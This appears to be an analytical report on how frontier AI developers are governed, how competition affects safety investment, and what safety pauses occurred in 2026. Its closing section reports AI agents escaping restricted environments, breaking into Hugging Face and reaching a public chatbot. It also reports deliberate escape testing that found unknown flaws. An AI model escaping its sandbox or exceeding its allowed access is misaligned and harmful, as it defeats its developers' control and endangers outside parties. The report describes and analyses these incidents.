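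OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can also remove directors, but only up to a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

After the October 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the commercial company, Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but changed the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit and had to approve changes to it.

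The attorneys general also obtained an unusually strict rule that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors have no such rule and must balance the mission against profit even when they discuss a dangerous model. OpenAI dropped the word "safe" from its mission in the restructuring, but Fried thinks this matters little because the attorneys general still require attention to safety.

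OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, normally decides whether to release a model. Under the company's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule OpenAI's chief executive on safety. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the committee can require further safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This matters because management helps set those thresholds. The committee could also respond to a new kind of danger that OpenAI's safety framework did not cover, without waiting for the company to rewrite the framework.

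A committee can stop a release only if it learns about the danger in time. Suppose Altman approves a model on Monday for release on Wednesday, and the safety staff disagree about one test. The model will be released unless someone tells the committee and its members act within two days. If every major release required the committee's approval, management would have to bring the model to the committee first.

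Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. OpenAI says it set up the boards this way so that the mission and commercial success would advance together. The overlap gives the Foundation's directors more information, but they must also check decisions they helped to make. Altman was on both boards when the structure took effect.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that directors in this position would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $2.6 billion. The directors would not lose this money personally, but they would have less to give to causes they favour. Fried and Reiter think this could make them less willing to sacrifice profit.

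OpenAI has two people in positions meant to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. The attorneys general require this of the committee's chair but not its other members. In September 2026 the Foundation also appointed Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what management tells the directors without sharing responsibility for the company's profits.

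Fried is less impressed by the reforms. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI's directors are hardly more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. But he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. Gioino also reports that Altman selected the current board, although one director, Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss him in 2023.

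OpenAI's leaders cannot easily change these rules by themselves. The Foundation can veto any change to the company's public benefit. The attorneys general can intervene if OpenAI breaks the conditions they set, though they may lack the staff or political support to do so. Fried also thinks OpenAI could ask them to loosen the conditions if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

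The committee is not publicly known to have used its power to halt a release that management wanted. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026, but management may have made those decisions without any pressure from the committee. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish the committee's deliberations. A committee could also have a large effect without using its power, if managers dropped plans they expected it to reject.

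### Overseers who do too much

Most critics worry that trustees and non-profit directors will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter argue that they could also do too much, because overseers who answer to nobody may harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in protest. In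 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream permanently, and in 2025 it spun off its ice cream business.

Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably caused only part of this fall, because Unilever also faced rising costs and made an unpopular attempt to buy a large consumer health business during those months.

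Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's November 2023 crisis. Altman returned, three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. But nobody knows what those researchers would have achieved if they had stayed, or whether they would have left anyway. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

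Two failures are also too few to show that powerful overseers are a bad idea. The overseers in both cases may instead have had too little power. Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's staff could follow Altman to Microsoft. OpenAI's board might have succeeded with more support from employees.

Fried and Reiter favour a kill switch because it makes overseers moderate their demands. They think investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. This prediction is the weakest part of their argument, because investors and overseers are most likely to disagree when the evidence of danger is uncertain, as it often is for a new model. Investors might then remove the overseers, sincerely believing there was little danger, and nobody would learn who was right until after the release.

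After OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that she could see a similar crisis happening at Anthropic.

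### Google DeepMind within Alphabet

Hassabis is the only one of the five leaders who reports to another executive. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, can overrule or replace him, and Alphabet's board can replace Pichai. The board in turn depends on Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose Class B shares carry ten votes each and together give them just over half of all votes. Each has only about a quarter, so if they disagreed about a dangerous model, other shareholders could decide the outcome.

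DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure that would have given the laboratory more control over its technology. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that year. Hassabis therefore has no legal right to refuse if Alphabet wants a model released sooner than he does. He can still argue or threaten to resign, and Alphabet would find him hard to replace.

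Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Their members work for the company, so they can bring expert knowledge to a decision but cannot easily defy the executives who employ them. Google announced its only outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees protested against one of the members.

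The closest thing to a safety committee on Alphabet's board is its Audit and Compliance Committee, which oversees many kinds of risk. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium filed a shareholder proposal to make AI an explicit part of the committee's duties. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. Because Page and Brin together hold just over half the votes, no proposal can pass if they both vote against it.

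### Meta

Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and holds about 61% of the company's shareholder votes, although he owns about 13% of its shares. Meta's directors can formally dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Under Meta's 2025 frontier safety policy, senior leaders decide whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable.

Ferrell and Liang found that firms with a larger gap between a dominant shareholder's votes and financial stake tended to have lower CSR ratings. Meta's record on child safety is consistent with this. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had tried for years to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Without control of the company, these shareholders could not make Zuckerberg act on their warnings.

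Regulators have limited Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta on privacy. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company, then called Facebook, $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order and required it to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. A regulator could impose a similar committee for AI safety, though Zuckerberg would still elect the directors who served on it.

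Zuckerberg has also given up some power voluntarily. Since 2020, an Oversight Board that Meta funds through a separate trust has made binding decisions on whether the company should restore or remove particular posts. The board has no authority over AI releases. Zuckerberg could create a body with that authority, but Meta is not publicly known to have one.

### xAI within SpaceX

Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. When SpaceX went public, the Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to the dominant voting control the listing gave him. Like Meta's chief executive, he could replace directors who opposed him.

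SpaceX's board has no publicly known committee with a specific duty to oversee AI safety. The merger may also have made oversight harder, because SpaceX's directors have to supervise rockets, satellites and data centres as well as AI models. A director who understands rocket engines well may be unable to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was adequate.

Regulators have no power over xAI's models comparable to their power to ground a rocket after an accident. Customers, employees and courts can penalize Musk for a dangerous release, but none of them can forbid it in advance.

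### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks the companies for internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

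Some signatories already had a committee like the one the accord calls for. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee existed before the accord, and its power to stop a release is clearer than the accord requires. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in the prospectus it filed four weeks after signing, but it had begun preparing the prospectus before it signed, so it may not have created the committee in response to the accord. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are not publicly known to have created a board committee for AI safety since September.

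Such a committee could still help at a founder-controlled company. Its members could ask for test results, hear from worried employees and put their objections on record. A founder who ignored a written warning would find it harder to claim after an accident that nobody had foreseen the danger. But members who can lose their seats for disagreeing have less reason to write that warning, so they would need protection against removal, as members of Meta's privacy committee have. Outside auditors would also help, because the committee would not have to rely on management alone for information.

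The table compares who holds each power at the five developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects directors | Trust elects four of seven; founders control the votes for three | OpenAI Foundation | Alphabet's shareholders; Page and Brin have just over half the votes | Zuckerberg | Musk |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board | Alphabet's management | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it | SpaceX's board, but Musk can replace it |
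| Who decides on a release | Management, with no known duty to defer to the board | Altman or a designated alternative | Google's executives, after internal review | Senior executives | Management under Musk |
| Who else can halt it | The board | Safety and Security Committee | Alphabet's board | The board, in form only | SpaceX's board, in form only |
| Who can change the rules | Several parties together; founders and employees can overrule the trust | The Foundation, within the attorneys general's conditions | Alphabet's board, with Page and Brin's support | Zuckerberg | Musk |
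| Known use to stop a release leaders wanted | None | None | None | None | None |

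## Does competition raise or lower safety investment in theory and in other industries?

Competition tends to raise spending on safety that customers will pay for and lower spending on safety that mainly protects other people. It affects even leaders whom nobody can overrule, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, because they can still lose customers and researchers to rivals. Researchers who have modelled AI development reach opposite conclusions about how competition affects safety, partly because their models cover different harms. Evidence from other industries is also mixed. US manufacturers invested more in corporate social responsibility after foreign competition increased, but vehicle testing stations in New York passed a larger share of cars when they had more rivals nearby.

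### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

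A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting precautions seldom decides the race.

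Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. For each small unit of safety a team gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e. But lower safety adds risk when the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team that probably won't win has less to lose by cutting its precautions.

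If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5, its only rival's is 1.2, and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which is its lead of 0.3 divided by e, and runs a 40% risk of disaster. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the rival doesn't try. With a lead of 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80% risk.

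The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with the highest enmity (e = 1). The risks are averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, and x is the winner's capability.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk with two teams, µ = 2 | Risk with five teams, µ = 2 | Risk with two teams, µ = 4 | Risk with five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
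| No capabilities | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | lead/e | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing about capabilities when µ is 2. Extra teams raise the risk everywhere in the table, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability, because weak teams take the largest risks and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, gives some support to the idea that weaker competitors take more risks.

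Surprisingly, the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is safer when teams know less about one another's capabilities. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms have more difficulty keeping to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. The results are compatible because Armstrong's teams cannot make agreements. When capabilities are secret, a leader isn't under the pressure of knowing that a rival is close behind, but rivals also can't check that everyone has slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

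The percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out most of the commercial side of AI development. It has one winner, one release and no customers, whereas real developers sell a series of models. A company that comes second can still earn billions of dollars, and it can copy what the first company spent heavily to learn. If being first is worth little, the teams have little reason to cut safety.

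### A market in which safety sells

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The provider bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

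The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, and each firm can add further training with its own data before it competes for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how expensive mistakes are. The firm uses k pieces of its own safety data, and the provider uses n. ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the firm's work, and β measures how quickly mistakes fall with more data.

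Each firm adds data until its total, k + n^ρ, reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

unless the provider has already done that much. λ is the cost of one piece of data, and A is how much profit the firm gains when its costs fall. Part of that gain comes from customers it takes from rivals. The rivals' losses cancel this part for the industry as a whole, so firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

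The next table shows this calculation for firms that sell close substitutes, with β set to 1 and Tsoy's similarity measure set to 0.8 out of 1. Each figure is the amount of safety data per firm, scaled so that two competing firms choose 100 each.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| What each firm chooses | 100 | 80 |
| Best for the industry's total profits | 77 | 42 |
| Best for profits and customers' benefits together | 107 | 73 |

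With five firms, competition pushes safety investment above even the level that is best for firms and customers together. But each of the five invests less than each firm did when there were two, because it sells less and so gains less from avoiding mistakes. Competition therefore raises safety relative to what the firms would choose if they cooperated, but not necessarily in absolute terms.

More firms do raise the provider's own investment. One round of training by the provider saves work for every firm that uses the model, and the provider collects part of each firm's saving through its fee. If firms pay a subscription and still do some training themselves, the provider chooses

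n = (mφρλ/λp)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where m is the number of firms, λp is the provider's cost for one piece of data, and φ is its bargaining power, between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, twice as many firms lead the provider to use four times as much safety data.

The provider may still invest too little, because it pays for the training before it bargains and then receives only a share of the benefit. With both φ and ρ at 0.5, it uses a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more, but each negotiates only its own fee. Competition among the firms can also lower the provider's investment. If they pay for each token, the unit of text that a model processes, the provider invests less when their products become more alike.

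Tsoy considers rival providers only briefly, in an extension where they lower the provider's fees but leave its safety investment unchanged. The result assumes that firms find it hard to switch providers and that no provider gains by releasing a model first, so it is weak evidence about whether competition from Google makes OpenAI or Anthropic hurry.

### Whose harm a developer has to pay for

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies everyday errors, such as offensive language and unqualified advice. This largely explains why his conclusion differs from the race model's, because customers have little reason to pay more for safeguards that only protect strangers.

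Suppose a provider serves 1,000 firms and is considering a safeguard that costs $20 million. If the safeguard saves each firm $50,000 in refunds and complaints, the firms save $50 million in total, and the provider recovers its cost if it can raise its fees by at least 40% of that amount. If the safeguard instead prevents $50 million of harm to people outside those firms and saves the firms nothing, the provider cannot raise its fees. A rival that left out the safeguard could charge less or release its model sooner.

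Liability can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but it doesn't always increase safety investment. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't change safety investment, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the harm. If training can prevent little of it, new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, which can reduce investment.

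A large prize for being first can lead a developer to take large risks even when it would suffer from a disaster itself. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the race model leaves every team with nothing. The teams still cut their precautions, and a team's own caution does not protect it from a careless rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly assumes that winner and loser both bear the catastrophe, and argues that the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, only the participants who ignore safety bear the risk of disaster, but they also move faster, so they still have a reason to take it.

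### When developers can cooperate

If every developer would prefer all of them to be careful, they might agree to be. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the conditions under which such cooperation makes sense. All three worked with OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, a developer gains by being careful if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

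Here p is the probability that its rival will be careful. The developer gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. Five changes make cooperation more attractive:

- more trust that the rival will be careful (a higher p);
- a larger benefit when both are careful (a higher a);
- a smaller loss from being the only careful one (a higher b);
- a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower c);
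- a worse result when both are careless (a lower d).

For example, suppose a developer's payoff is 8 if both developers are careful (a), 2 if only it is careful (b), 10 if only its rival is careful (c), and 4 if neither is (d). Both do better if both are careful than if neither is, but each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so a developer will be careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. If a fine or an angry customer lowers c to 7, a developer will be careful when it is more than 67% sure that its rival will be. If customers who stay loyal during a delay also raise b to 3, it needs to be only a little more than 50% sure.

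A close race makes cooperation harder because a careless developer has more to gain by overtaking a careful one. This agrees with the race model's result that a small lead is dangerous. Cooperation is easier when developers deal with each other repeatedly, because one that breaks its word can expect its rivals to retaliate.

Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, though they also gain by being early, is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures. They also compare self-regulation in the nuclear and chemical industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and helps operators share good practice, is considered by many people to be more successful than the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care. One likely reason is that the institute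 has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose serious penalties.

Developers could agree on safety and still compete in research and sales, but they would have to make sure the agreement complied with antitrust law and settle what counts as careful. Askell and colleagues admit that their analysis treats care as all or nothing and assumes that each company can see what the other has done. In practice, care can vary by degree, and a developer that cuts a test from six weeks to four may not think it has broken the agreement.

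Cooperation also achieves only what the developers want. If they all accept a risk that the public would reject, they have no reason to cooperate on reducing it, and an agreement among them would leave the public exposed to it.

### When foreign competition increased

Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied what US manufacturers did after the government cut import tariffs, which made it easier for foreign rivals to sell in the United States. She used 34 large cuts from 1992 onwards, which lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% on average.

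Flammer matched 254 firms in the affected industries with 254 firms in related industries that had no such cut. The matching used earlier CSR, size, profitability, market valuation, cash and debt. She then used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups' KLD strengths over the three years before and after the cuts.

Firms facing more foreign competition gained 0.32 to 0.40 more strengths than the others, or about 18% to 23% of the average of 1.75 before the cuts. The two groups had followed almost the same path for the five years before the cuts, and the gap became clear two years after them.

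A tariff cut of 1.3 percentage points is probably large enough to matter, since it is slightly larger than the fall in tariffs on Canadian goods after the 1989 trade agreement. Managers also seem to have noticed the cuts. After the later cuts, affected firms became 38% more likely to discuss increasing competition in their annual reports, compared with 7% for the matched firms. The results were similar when Flammer adjusted for advertising spending, although this adjustment would miss firms publicising their good works without buying advertisements.

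The extra CSR went mainly to customers and employees rather than to society at large or the environment, and the effect was stronger at firms that sold directly to consumers. We would expect this if firms were trying to keep the people they depended on. It also makes the study less reassuring about catastrophic AI risks, because most people at risk are neither customers nor employees.

*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* used data on firms and competition laws in 48 countries and found that stronger competition also led firms to do more CSR between 2002 and 2015. The effect was larger where social norms favoured fair treatment of others. Like the American manufacturers, these firms appeared to be strengthening their relationships with workers, suppliers and customers.

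### When customers wanted weaker checks

Drivers in New York State have to get their cars' emissions tested at private stations. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while the neighbours breathe the exhaust if a polluting car passes. Most stations also repair cars, so a lenient test can win a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year on other work.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Leniency increased with each additional competitor up to the sixth, by a smaller amount each time. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less.

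Differences in how clean drivers' cars are in crowded areas are unlikely to explain this result. Only nearby stations that could take each other's customers had a significant effect on leniency. Competition also had a larger effect on the tests that were easiest to manipulate. For example, mechanics could cheat on the tailpipe test for cars built before 1996 by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

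Competition increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones, probably because new stations had few regular customers and a high risk of closing. The effect was smaller at stations whose customers were unlikely to leave. The study was not an experiment, but together these results are strong evidence that fear of losing customers weakened the tests.

Competition can encourage dishonesty without doing much harm to outsiders. Bennett and colleagues describe research by Snyder on American liver-transplant centres, which exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Centres that faced competition did this more, and one way they did it was to admit patients to intensive care who didn't need it. Because rival centres did the same, the net effect on patients' health was negligible. Becker and Milbourn found a more harmful effect in finance, where the entry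 of a third bond-rating agency led to higher but less accurate ratings.

Carmakers have also broken pollution rules under competitive pressure. Volkswagen installed devices that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers who compared carmakers found more cheating where competition was stronger. They used measurements of cars' actual emissions instead of laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's devices had made unreliable.

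### The closest match to frontier AI

For catastrophic risks, frontier AI most resembles the car industry under pollution rules. In both industries, the buyer gets a faster or cheaper product, strangers bear much of the harm, and regulators depend on tests that the maker may be able to pass without making the product safer. Competition in such a market rewards a company for the performance its customers notice.

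Flammer's manufacturers are a better comparison for everyday reliability. A business that uses Claude or ChatGPT soon notices wrong answers and can switch to a competitor. The same developer could therefore respond to a new rival by reducing ordinary mistakes while cutting research on preventing a catastrophe. A single measure of its safety spending might show no change.

AI developers differ from carmakers in two ways that have opposite effects on their caution. A carmaker can survive the harm from one polluting car, whereas a catastrophe could destroy an AI developer, which gives the developer more reason to be careful. But nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a disaster the way they can measure a car's exhaust, so an AI developer can more easily persuade itself and its customers that it has done enough.

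The New York testing stations are most like the companies that may audit AI developers. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that objects to a release risks losing the next contract to a more lenient competitor. Because there are only a few large developers, losing even one could be expensive for an auditor. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to developers.

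## What have AI developers given up for safety under competitive pressure?

AI developers paused training and delayed models for safety reasons several times in 2026, usually for weeks and mostly after their own models had misbehaved. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because it expected competitors to carry on. It still accepted delays that year, so a company's written policy is an unreliable guide to what it will give up for safety.

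### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic adopted its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. A 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Both commitments applied regardless of what competitors did, although Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy.

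Since February 24, 2026, most of Anthropic's promises to delay have depended on competitors. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations. The last row of the table describes a fourth, for which Anthropic makes no such promise.

| Situation | Old promise | New promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
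| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Pause only if its own safeguards are inadequate | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No promise to delay |

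Anthropic's two new promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. It no longer promises to wait in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the previous section's race model.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the danger was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and policymakers cared more about competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable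 states from stealing model weights, as "currently not possible".

Ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic struggled to persuade other companies and governments, but they are a weak reason to drop the pledge. A cautious company can treat a doubtful case as dangerous, as Anthropic had already done. The security problem is a better reason, because promising to wait for impossible safeguards means promising to stop indefinitely. Competition gives a company more to lose by waiting, but it doesn't make the safeguards impossible.

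Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument rests on the assumption that Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping, which is a convenient belief for a company with billions of dollars of sales at stake. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In February, it withdrew a promise to give up future revenue, but it is not known to have cancelled any pause already under way.

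People disagree about how firm the old promise was. An Anthropic employee wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some of those employees may have turned down other jobs because they believed this, in which case the promise helped Anthropic recruit before the company had to give anything up for it.

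Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thought admitting this was better than quietly breaking them. In place of the pledge, the company now publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The rewrite therefore didn't directly cut current safety spending. The competitor conditions have also lasted, at least in outline, since the version that took effect on July 8 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

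### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has left itself room to respond to less careful competitors. In April 2025 it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

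The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a nerve agent from a competitor's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little danger. But a model that could escape its developer's control adds a separate danger, regardless of what competitors have released. OpenAI would decide whether the increase in risk was meaningful.

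Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to remain more careful than the least careful developer. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

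These clauses could weaken safeguards even if every developer wanted to be careful. Suppose one company releases a model with a weak filter because it wrongly thinks the model is harmless. A second company could cite that release to loosen its own filter, and a third could cite both. Public acknowledgement makes this less likely, because outsiders can object before the practice spreads. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not publicly known to have used their clauses this way.

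### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its frontier safety policy. On August 7, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

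On August 18 OpenAI said it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements before continuing (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

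OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it paused work on the model. The new monitoring may be a more lasting sacrifice. It adds about 20% to computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, so if the extra 20% applied to most of the company's advanced training all year, it would use far more computing power than the pause left idle.

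The second pause began on September 20, when an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them for tasks that involved outside tools.

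That pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company relied on, and some agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1.

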